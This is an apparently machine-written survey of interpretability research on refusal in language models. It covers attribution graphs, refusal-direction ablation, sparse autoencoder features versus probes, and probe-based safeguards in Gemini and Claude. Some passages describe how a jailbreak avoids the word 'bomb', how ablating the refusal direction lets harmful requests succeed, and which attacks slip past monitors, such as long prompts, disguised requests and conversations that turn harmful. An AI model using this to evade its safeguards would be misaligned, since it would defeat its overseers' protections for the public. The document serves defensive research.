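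The group also used the graphs to study a jailbreak in which the prompt never contains the word "bomb" and the model has to assemble it from clues. The model produced the letters through separate, parallel steps, and the graph contained no sign that it represented the whole word beforehand. Once the word appeared in the reply, features for bombs became active, but features for a request to make one mostly did not. When the group artificially activated a "make a bomb" feature at that point, the model could refuse immediately. Activating more general bomb features did not have this effect at any strength the group tried. In this case, at least, refusal depended on the model combining the topic with the request.

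### Declining to answer about an unknown person

Claude 3.5 Haiku also declines some harmless questions because it lacks the answer. Lindsey and colleagues gave it an unfamiliar name, asking which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it apologised and replied that it could not find a record of such a person. When they asked the same question about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball".

The graphs suggest that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default in conversations, and that features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. When the model recognises a name, features for known people and known answers suppress this group, and the model replies.

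Activating the known-answer features on the Batkin question made the model name a sport, such as chess. The same mechanism may explain some invented answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Several known-answer features were weakly active, presumably because the name was familiar, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

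Contrary to expectation, activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question did not make the model decline. Many of the interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

The two kinds of refusal seem to start differently. Features for specific harms activate one, while the other is on until something suppresses it. This supports the view that models have several mechanisms for detecting when to refuse, even if a shared direction can control whether they refuse.

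### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The work is also slow. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimates that it takes a few hours of human effort for a prompt of only tens of words. At three hours each, analyzing the graphs for 200 harmful requests would take one person about 15 working weeks. Both estimates date from March 2025, when Anthropic suggested that AI assistance might help speed up the analysis.

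One failure particularly relevant to refusal is that the method takes attention patterns as given and does not explain why a head attends to one token rather than another. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed information moving from the correct option to the answer, but not how the model had identified that option. In the jailbreak example, the researchers could explain only part of why the model eventually refused, because an important step ran through attention. In July 2025, Anthropic's research series *Transformer Circuits Thread* published a method that explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds them to the graphs.

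The graphs also leave out inactive features by default. To explain a successful jailbreak, researchers need to know why the refusal features stayed inactive, but there are tens of millions of inactive features. One solution is to compare the prompt with a similar one that the model refuses, as the group did with known and unknown names.

Unusual text causes another problem. Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace why a model refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not tell what had activated the refusal features. Safety researchers often want to explain this kind of prompt, but the transcoder is least accurate on text unlike its training data.

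### Components that write to the refusal direction

Another approach is to start with the refusal direction and look for the components that produce it. Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, the amount of refusal in an activation x is a sum of contributions:

x · r̂ = e · r̂ + a₁ · r̂ + m₁ · r̂ + a₂ · r̂ + m₂ · r̂ + …

Here e is the token's embedding, and a and m are the outputs of the attention and MLP parts of each layer. Arditi and colleagues used this property to find the attention heads that write most strongly to the refusal direction in a small Qwen model. When they added an automatically optimised jailbreak text to harmful requests, these heads wrote much less along that direction, and their attention moved from the request to the added text. This suggests that the heads normally carry information about the request to the point where the reply begins, though the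 experiment covered one model and one such text.

In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) studied whole attention and MLP components in four models with up to 24 billion parameters. They considered every component before the layer where ablating the refusal direction worked best. They removed the direction only from the outputs of selected components, instead of from the residual stream, and gradually selected fewer components. Removing it from 28–48% of the components was enough to retain 88–101% of the original effect on refusal.

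The components outside the selection had almost no effect in Gemma 2 2B and Phi-4 Mini, where 1.6% and 3.3% of harmful requests succeeded. The success rates were 17.8% in Mistral Small and 34.6% in Qwen3 4B, so the signal is more redundant in those models.

Intervening on fewer components can also do less damage to a model's other abilities. In Phi-4 Mini, removing the direction from every earlier component lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 22 points, while limiting the intervention to the selected components lowered it by 2. The difference was much smaller in the other three models.

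Attention components made the largest individual contributions to the direction, which fits the results of Arditi and colleagues. MLPs contributed less, and two in Qwen3 4B pushed against refusal. Together, the selected components accounted for only 50–63% of the direction, and many small contributions made up the rest.

Siu and colleagues also report that about half of the residual stream's entries carry most of the effect. They kept the largest entries of the refusal direction until these made up 95% of its squared length, which took 51–54% of the entries. A direction with entries drawn at random from a normal distribution would need about 55%. The refusal direction is therefore hardly more concentrated than a random one, and the number of entries does not support their interpretation that some entries have a special role.

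### Is a circuit that large an explanation?

The selections in the four models contain only 10 to 13 components, but each component is the entire attention or MLP part of a layer, and an MLP contains thousands of neurons that also do unrelated work. Each selection includes five to eight consecutive MLPs just before the layer where the researchers measured the direction. This narrows down where the model assembles the refusal signal, but does not show how the model assembles it.

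The circuit for names explains more because each group of heads has a role, and researchers used those roles to predict a new kind of error. Siu and colleagues do not assign such roles to their components, and they claim only that their selections are sufficient, not that they are minimal. Their experiment also stops at the layer where they measure the direction, so it does not cover the later components that turn the signal into words. The attribution graphs do include plausible roles for features, but only for one prompt at a time.

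A small circuit would not necessarily be better. If refusal depends on many detectors for different kinds of harm, an accurate circuit for all refusals has to be large. People could still understand it if its parts fell into a few groups with clear roles, as the 26 heads do.

### Circuits of neurons and models with fewer connections

Some researchers avoid transcoders and build circuits from the model's own neurons. Arora and colleagues (2026) found that about a hundred MLP neurons were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject. They also repeated the question about the state containing Dallas and found small sets of neurons for the intermediate steps. Neuron circuits need no separately trained dictionary and avoid the errors from replacing the MLPs.

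Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoder features scored clearly better than neurons on interpretability and on how completely the graphs explained the output. But they selected neurons with a simple cut-off on activation strength, whereas Arora and colleagues selected them by their estimated effect on the output, so the two results are compatible. Neither group used neurons to trace refusal.

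Developers could also train models whose circuits are easier to find. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained small models in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark, the circuits were small enough to describe step by step. However, sparser models were less capable at a given size, and the researchers struggled to keep larger ones interpretable. The method therefore can't yet provide a full circuit for refusal in a leading chat model.

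Even an incomplete map of the connections between features can help researchers choose which ones to test. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of preliminary results from May, describes two features that both seem to represent the colour green. Suppressing the first changed the model's answer about the colour of grass from green to red, but suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature connects mainly to features for the numerical colour codes used in web design, and suppressing it did change the answer when the researchers asked for the code for green instead.

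The researchers then assembled ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature affected the model's answer to a particular prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely they were to affect the answer, and scored the position of the correct one from 0 (first) to 1 (last). Random ranking would average 0.5. Given only the text examples that activated each feature most strongly, Claude scored 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding the output words that each feature promotes and the later features it connects to improved the score to 0.355, which in a group of four would place the correct feature about second on average. The improvement is useful but small, and ten groups are few. The poor result with text examples alone matters more, because researchers usually name features from such examples.

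### Why different circuits can pass the same test

Redundancy is one reason a model may have more than one faithful circuit. In the earlier example with two routes, {A}, {B} and {A, B} all match the model's score. In real models, the result can also depend on details of the search. When Siu and colleagues changed their thresholds and the way they broke ties, they obtained similar selections that shared 8 to 12 components, which made up most of each selection.

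Transcoders add another source of disagreement, because they can reproduce a model's activations through different steps from the ones the model uses. Suppose that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C makes the model refuse. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder can write to many layers at once, so a single feature for A could also supply the outputs of B and C. The resulting graph would run directly from A to the refusal and match the model on every prompt. But the graph would omit B, even though ablating B in the real model would stop the refusal.

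*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model whose true circuit is known. Common sparsity penalties encourage the shortcut because one active feature incurs a smaller penalty than three. The study also gives preliminary evidence that ordinary and cross-layer transcoders sometimes imply very different circuits for the same behaviour in real language models. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the risk. On one pair of graphs for the same prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary ones. Shorter paths are easier to read, but they may leave out some steps that the model actually performs.

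The intermediate steps in refusal matter in practice because a monitor for harmful requests can rely on one of them, the harmfulness signal. A circuit that skips this step could predict the model's replies equally well, but it would not show that such a monitor is possible. To choose between the two circuits, researchers have to intervene on the intermediate step, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the request about bleach and ammonia. Their results favour a circuit with a separate harmful-request step, but they tested only one prompt in one model.

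## How the methods compare with simpler ones

SAE features and attribution graphs give researchers explanations they can read, but nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check them against. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore tested SAEs on a task that can be described without mentioning interpretability. Success on such a task is easy to measure and to compare with a baseline, the simpler method people would otherwise use. An explanation can be correct without being useful for any particular task. But the group reasoned that if SAEs are eventually going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already make possible something that is hard to do without them.

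### Detecting harmful intent

The DeepMind group tested how well classifiers could recognise harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. A request counted as harmful even if a jailbreak had made the model answer it, so the classifiers had to detect harmfulness rather than refusal.

The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless instructions from another. The validation set had 1,014 more examples from the same sources. The 3,850 test examples came from other datasets, including one of harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake. The group also disguised some requests, placing harmful ones inside jailbreaks and making others harmless by changing the task, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The test set used different disguises from the training set.

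The researchers expected SAEs to do well on this unfamiliar data. A linear probe has a weight for every entry of the activation, so it can use any pattern that separates the training examples, including irrelevant ones such as formatting. A classifier limited to a few SAE features might have to rely on relevant concepts, such as danger or violence, which should still be informative when the datasets and disguises change.

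They measured performance by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If three harmful requests score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.2, only one of the six harmful-harmless pairs (0.4 and 0.5) is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but using the classifier to block requests requires choosing one.

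The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar data, where it put roughly one pair in a thousand in the wrong order. Single SAE features did much worse and could not fit even the training data. Groups of about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on new examples from the same sources, but their performance dropped more than the probe's on the unfamiliar data. The researchers had predicted the opposite.

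Fine-tuning the SAE on conversations closed about half the gap to the linear probe. The best single feature then came close to the probe in some cases, and with five or more features the gap was generally small. But the linear probe still performed better and needed far less compute. The DeepMind team gave SAE research a lower priority because of these results and negative results from other groups.

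### What the SAE leaves out

A classifier with 20 features could fail because 20 are too few, or because the SAE has lost information that the task needs. To test the second explanation, Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions, which combine all the active features. The table shows how much lower this probe scored than the one on the original activations.

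| SAE | Loss on training data | Loss on new data from the same sources | Loss on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on conversations | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

If the original probe scores 0.999 on unfamiliar data, a loss of 0.048 raises the share of wrongly ordered pairs from about 0.1% to about 5%. The limit on the number of features is therefore not the whole explanation. The reconstruction seems to lack information that helps a probe work on new data, which a test on familiar data would hardly have revealed. The reconstruction may also keep that information but make misleading patterns easier for a probe to learn.

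Smith and colleagues suggest several reasons why the features did worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help much. The SAE may have missed some of the relevant concepts or learned them badly. Misleading patterns may also have their own SAE features, so a classifier restricted to a few features could still use those patterns. They suspect a mixture of these causes, and training better SAEs could fix only some of them.

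### Probes on 113 datasets

A single task could be unusually unfavourable to SAEs, so *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) collected 113 classification tasks, such as recognising basketball players' names, front-page headlines and ungrammatical sentences. It compared classifiers using 16 or 128 SAE features with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression, a common way to train a linear probe. The paper used activations from Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

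With so many methods and datasets, some SAE classifier is bound to score best on some dataset by luck. The researchers guarded against this by simulating the choice of someone who sees only the validation scores. If the best standard method scores 0.90 on validation data and an SAE classifier scores 0.92, this person would choose the SAE classifier. If it then scores 0.88 on the test data and the standard method would have scored 0.89, having the SAE available has made the result 0.01 worse.

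With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE classifier on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected this, so they also tried conditions in which a probe on raw activations might learn the wrong pattern. They used as few as two training examples, made one class much rarer than the other, or mislabeled up to half of the training examples. SAEs did not improve average performance in any of these conditions.

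SAE classifiers also generalised worse on eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", a single SAE feature scored 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on a French translation, because it did not respond to the French phrase. The feature's description, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate this limit.

The result can depend on the choice of baseline. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE classifiers that used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, the share of tasks on which SAEs did better rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the competing probes used only the last token. When the group added a probe that also combined information from the whole text, the SAEs' share fell to 8.7%.

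In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels report that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they worked hard on the baseline. They also compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant, even though SAEs had become substantially better at reconstructing activations.

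A reader of their post objected that every task used the same layer, which the researchers had chosen because the standard methods did best there. If the model represents a concept more clearly at another layer, a probe on raw activations can compensate by combining many weakly related signals, but a classifier limited to a few features cannot. One reply agreed that using one layer slightly favours the probes but doubted that it mattered much.

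### Steering towards 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared detection and steering methods on two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from published descriptions of SAE features. A language model wrote 144 training examples for each concept, half of them containing the concept.

For steering, each method had to make the model include the concept while answering an unrelated instruction. A language model judged from 0 to 2 how well the reply included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

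score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0, so a method cannot score well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" endlessly. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
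| LoRA, an inexpensive form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Prompting was clearly the best way to steer the models. This is unsurprising, since developers train chat models to follow instructions, and an instruction to mention a topic is easy to follow. Prompting may have a smaller lead in defending against jailbreaks, where the user's prompt works against the developer's instructions.

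The difference in means beat SAE features at both detection and steering. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but steered worse than SAE features. This supports the earlier distinction between the direction from which a concept is easiest to read and the direction that changes it.

Much of the SAEs' poor detection score comes from the automatic descriptions of their features, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge tend to focus on individual words and miss more abstract concepts. When they instead used the labelled examples to choose a feature for each concept, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, which closes about 90% of the gap to the difference in means. However, counting words scored 0.914, so the detection task may have been too easy to distinguish the better methods. Choosing features with labelled examples did not improve steering.

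### Choosing features by what they do

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, offer an explanation for that last result. They distinguish input features, which respond to the input text, from output features, which affect the model's output. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, input features were common in early layers and output features in late ones, and few features were strong in both roles. An input feature can detect a concept well and still be nearly useless for steering. Steering with one feature for the word "primary" had no useful effect at moderate strengths and made the model repeat "school" at high strength.

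To find output features, the group first lists the 20 tokens that a feature's direction would most favour if it went straight to the unembedding. They then turn up the feature on a neutral opening and look at the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions:

P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

output score = P with the feature turned up − P without it

Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, and a feature for hair raises the probability of the word "hair" from nearly zero to 0.8, making it the most likely token. The feature's output score is then about 0.8. Computing this score requires no labelled examples and takes one run of the model per feature.

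Arad and colleagues applied this filter to the AxBench features for Gemma 2 9B, keeping only those with an output score of at least 0.1. Compared with their own unfiltered repeat of the AxBench experiment, the filter raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. They describe a two- to threefold improvement because they compare the filtered scores with those AxBench reported, 0.191 and 0.140.

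The filtered scores are close to those of LoRA (0.602 and 0.580), but prompting scored about 1.07 at both layers. The comparison is biased toward the SAE features, because their average excludes every concept whose feature failed the filter, while the averages for LoRA and prompting include all concepts.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, improved the descriptions instead. They labelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites whose users tag their posts by topic. A feature active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" got that label. They kept the 50 best matches, steered Gemma 2 9B with those features, and on several of the websites came close to AxBench's reported score for LoRA. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, which suggests that better labels alone can solve much of the problem.

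Prompting also scored higher on these labels than on the AxBench concepts and remained ahead of the SAE features. The labels were probably easier for any method, so comparing scores on them with LoRA's score on the original concepts is not quite fair. Jørgensen and Hansen consider SAE steering more useful for checking what a feature represents than for production, because they see steering as a form of "controlled damage" to the model.

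*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the features with the highest statistical scores, which are the ones usually chosen, are not the best for steering. Features with directions similar to a probe's tended to steer about equally well, so adding the pieces of a split feature may help. These studies show that AxBench underestimated SAE features, but they rely on extra selection steps, some of which need the labelled data that SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

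### What do these tests measure?

Marks objected that the DeepMind experiment was mostly a test of sparse classifiers. Even if an SAE separated a model's activations perfectly into concepts, a classifier limited to a few of them might generalise no better than an ordinary probe. For example, if harmful intent depended on 500 concepts, a classifier with 20 features could not represent it properly. He thought the result was as much evidence about the limits of interpretability in general as about SAEs.

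A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but that such a large one suggests the SAE failed to find the right concepts. The probe on reconstructions is better evidence for this than the sparse classifiers, because it could use all the features at once and still did worse.

Marks thinks a fairer test would let people choose which features a classifier may use, based on their understanding of those features. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar on a small scale. They took three tasks on which SAE classifiers generalised poorly, asked a language model to rank eight features by how relevant their descriptions were, and removed the least relevant. On two of the tasks, this raised the AUROC on unfamiliar data by 0.024 and 0.052, recovering only a small part of the drop from familiar data.

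*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether a good enough dictionary would make a difference. The study used artificial activations created from known concepts, so the true dictionary was known. In a simple version with three concepts, the training data contains the first concept together with the second, and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. A classifier trained to detect the first concept can then succeed in training by relying partly on the second, but it will fail when the first appears with the third.

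An algorithm that searches for the best sparse combination separately for each activation was about 97% accurate on new combinations when given the true dictionary, even with 10,000 concepts. When it had to learn the dictionary itself, it reached about 92% with at most 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe. SAEs had no consistent advantage over the probe. Replacing the SAE's encoder with this algorithm did not help much, so the researchers think the main problem is the dictionary that the SAE learns.

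This is good evidence that finding the right concepts can help a classifier generalise, and that linear probes can fail too. It does not fully answer Marks, because the target in these experiments was always a single concept from the true dictionary, and harmful intent may not be such a concept.

The advantage almost disappeared in a real language model. On eight text classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, the average accuracy was 94.63% for an SAE, 95.62% for a linear probe and 95.79% for the alternative algorithm. The difference between the last two is too small to matter much in practice. However, these tasks did not include new combinations of concepts, where the alternative should help most.

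Good results on such tests can also be misleading. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which some components stayed at their random starting values throughout training. The partly random SAEs did about as well at detecting concepts with a single feature and at changing features to edit one fact without affecting others. An SAE can therefore score well on both tests without having learned the model's concepts, so future comparisons should include a partly random SAE as a baseline.

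### Finding faults in datasets

Smith and colleagues found SAEs more useful for checking their data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. When the researchers looked at the data, they realised that the harmful requests were all instructions, while the harmless set included questions. They removed this and other differences in formatting before running the final comparison.

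The correction probably helped the linear probe too, since the probe might otherwise have learned to detect question marks. The reported results therefore slightly understate the value of the SAE, which had improved the probe's training data. Smith and colleagues add that an SAE for one model can help check data intended for another, because the fault is in the text.

Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems in public datasets. In a collection of human and AI-written text, a sparse autoencoder feature that responded mainly to punctuation distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82. The AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. The group then ran an ordinary linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text. It was most active on punctuation, so the same problem in the dataset could be found with the simpler method.

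They also found an SAE feature that was active on ungrammatical sentences, including many that a widely used grammar dataset labels as grammatical. Three language models judged 1,000 of the dataset's sentences, and their majority verdict disagreed with the labels for 25% of them. A linear probe also picked out many of the mislabelled sentences.

The single feature was more accurate than the probe on the sentences where the models disagreed with the labels. But the two were about equally accurate over all sentences, so the feature must have done worse on those with correct labels. It seems useful for finding suspicious labels, but no better than the probe for judging grammar.

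Simpler methods eventually matched SAEs at finding these faults, but Kantamneni and Engels say that SAEs made the work considerably easier because researchers can look up existing descriptions of the features. They also expect their simpler method to miss some faults. A probe combines all the differences between two groups into one direction, so it may reveal only the most important one, whereas a list of SAE features can also show the second and third.

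### When nobody has named the target

Unlike SAEs, probes need a concept to be named as the target. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this difference explains most of the disagreement about SAEs. In the tests where SAEs did badly, researchers specified the concept in advance, for example by asking whether a text mentions dogs. In the more successful applications, researchers were trying to discover the concept.

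For example, researchers might want to know what makes people click on news headlines. An SAE trained on headlines has many features, including ones for protests, economic inequality and "how to" questions, and the researchers can check which features predict clicks. A linear probe could also predict clicks, but it would give them a single direction rather than a list of possible reasons.

Probes are well suited to detecting harmful requests because developers already know what they want to detect. To investigate why a model refuses some harmless requests, developers could instead use SAEs to look for features that suggest a cause, then test that cause with a probe or an intervention.

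SAEs should also be compared with simpler methods when they are used for discovery. In an auditing exercise that Marks helped to run, searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs. One participant in the discussion of the DeepMind results thought it was unclear whether SAEs suggest better hypotheses than methods that only examine a model's inputs and outputs. Such methods also work when researchers cannot access a model's activations, and they do not require training an SAE.

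## What deployment requires, and what is used today

A researcher can choose which prompts to study and can discard an experiment that fails. A company that offers a chat model to the public has to deal with whatever users type, and its mistakes affect real people. A method is deployable as a safeguard if it meets five requirements:

- It misses few harmful requests.
- It raises few false alarms on harmless ones.
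- It adds an acceptable cost to each request.
- It stays valid after developers retrain the model, or they can rebuild it cheaply.
- Developers know its error rate on new kinds of input.

Investigating a model before release is less demanding. A tool that is often wrong can still be useful, because a person can check each lead before anyone acts on it.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose that a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its detector has a sensitivity of 99%, so it catches 99% of the harmful requests, and a false-alarm rate of 1%, so it also flags 1% of the harmless ones:

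harmful requests caught: 100 × 0.99 = 99

false alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

share of alarms that are correct: 99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

If the service refused every flagged request, it would turn away about 101 harmless requests for each harmful one. Better sensitivity would hardly help, since a detector that caught all 100 would still be right in only 1% of its alarms. In general, if p is the share of requests that are harmful, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, then

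share of alarms that are correct = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

For half the alarms to be correct, f has to equal sp / (1 − p). In the example this is about 0.01%, or one false alarm per 10,000 harmless requests.

For the same reason, an excellent score on a test set can be misleading. The linear probe in Google DeepMind's comparison with SAEs ranked a harmless request above a harmful one in only about 0.1% of pairs. At that rate, about 1,000 of 999,900 harmless requests would, on average, score higher than a given harmful one.

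One remedy is a cascade, in which a detector that uses little compute screens every request and passes the suspicious ones to a detector that uses more. The second detector has to read only 10,098 requests. If it has the same error rates as the first and their errors are independent, the cascade catches 98 harmful requests and raises about 100 false alarms. In practice, errors are rarely independent. For example, a history student's question about a famous computer virus could easily set off both detectors.

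### Directions, features and circuits as safeguards

A direction takes the least computation of the three to use. The model has already computed the activation, so a detector only has to calculate one weighted sum. A harmfulness probe makes a better detector than the refusal direction, which some jailbreaks suppress. Developers have to recompute either one for each new model, but Arditi and colleagues needed only a few hundred prompts per model to find and check a refusal direction.

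Using a direction or feature to strengthen refusal also makes a model refuse more harmless requests. He and colleagues steered Qwen3 4B with one SAE feature, and at the rate they measured, a service would wrongly refuse about 277,000 more of every million harmless requests.

SAE features can work as detectors with little compute. Each one requires a single weighted sum, like a probe, so a full dictionary of 65,000 features takes about as much compute as 65,000 probes at the same layer. A safeguard that uses 20 features can skip the rest, unless the SAE is a TopK SAE, which has to compare them all. Missed cases are a bigger problem, because absorption can stop a feature from activating on some inputs it appears to cover, and groups of features generalised worse than a plain probe in DeepMind's tests. A feature's description also doesn't show how often the feature will be wrong. Kantamneni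 and colleagues found, for example, that the "living room" feature failed on French.

Retraining is also harder to handle with SAEs. If developers train a new dictionary, a rule such as "escalate when feature 550 is active" becomes meaningless, because the features have new numbers and many of the old ones may have no close match. Training the old dictionary a little further may avoid this, but someone would still have to check that the important features had kept their meaning.

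Circuits are furthest from meeting the requirements. An attribution graph explains one reply, takes hours of human work and has no threshold for raising an alarm. Automating the analysis would solve only part of the problem, because the graphs give satisfying insight into only a minority of prompts. Circuits could still help indirectly, by showing which intermediate step a probe should monitor.

### Probes in Gemini

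Google has added probes to the public version of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that informed this deployment. The researchers trained probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. For comparison, they also asked a separate language model to judge whether each request sought such help. Using a judge as capable as the model it monitors can double the cost of running the service. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the judges.

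False alarms are hard to avoid when monitoring for cyberattacks, because security professionals and students use the same vocabulary as attackers. The table shows results for a simple linear probe, the more elaborate probe that the group selected for further study, and Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge.

| Type of request | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | |
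| Ordinary coding requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Very long harmless prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Missed attacks** | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that turn harmful | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
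| Requests disguised by another model | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe missed almost every attack in a very long prompt because it averages its score over all the tokens:

score = (w · x₁ + w · x₂ + … + w · x_n) / n

Here w is the probe's list of weights and x₁ to x_n are the activations. Suppose a prompt contains 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, each scoring −1, and a harmful request of 100 tokens, each scoring +5. The average is about −0.999, almost the same as for the code alone. The selected probe instead computes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest, which in this example is +5. It also passes each activation through a small neural network first, so it is not linear.

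Keeping the highest score can cause more false alarms on long prompts, because harmless text has more chances to produce a high score. Another probe that kept the highest score caught every attack in the long prompts but also flagged 82% of the harmless ones. The group could instead have trained on long prompts. A probe trained this way missed 1.3% of the long attacks, but training cost 22 times as much.

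Even the selected probe would be unsuitable for refusing requests on its own, because it raises false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary coding requests, or 7,000 per million. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend a cascade that uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and sends the remaining requests to a language model. Their measure of overall error counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack, since attacks are so rare. Sending 8% of the test requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either method alone. A cascade could also achieve a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost, though the margins of error were wide.

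These results are strong on cost but mixed on everything else. They come from tests, so the live system's error rates may differ. The table shows how misleading a narrow test can be, since someone who had tested the linear probe only on short prompts would have expected it to miss 14% of attacks, not 99%. Kramár and colleagues also say that their techniques do not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

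### Probes in Claude

Anthropic combines a probe with a language model in a similar way, to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google's tests covered only the user's input, but Anthropic's probe also monitors the reply as Claude writes it.

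The probe is linear and uses activations from all layers, which worked better than using fewer. It still takes very little compute. For an open model with 46 layers and 4,096 entries per activation, such a probe needs about 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. The system uses a running average of the probe's scores so that one unusual token doesn't set off an alarm.

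If that average exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines both:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the threshold for refusal is 0, and a chemistry student's question scores +2 on the probe and −4 on the classifier. The final score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, so the student gets an answer. Combining the two helps because they tend to make different mistakes. On conversations written by people trying to break the safeguards, the probe's scores agreed less with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. This is an advantage of using activations, because the two-stage arithmetic above is most favourable when errors are independent.

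In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of requests, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. That is about 55,000 escalations and 500 flags per million requests. Some of the flags would be correct, so 500 is an upper limit on false alarms, a twentieth of the number in the earlier example. If 100 requests in a million were harmful and the system caught them all, the other 400 flags would be mistakes. The true share of harmful requests may be quite different.

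The extra computation also seems acceptable. An earlier version of the safeguard, which did not use activations, increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of traffic. Anthropic says the new version increases computation by about 1%. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic had already found that a monitor built on the model's own activations, which required as much computation as one additional layer, slightly outperformed a separate classifier that increased computation by about 25%.

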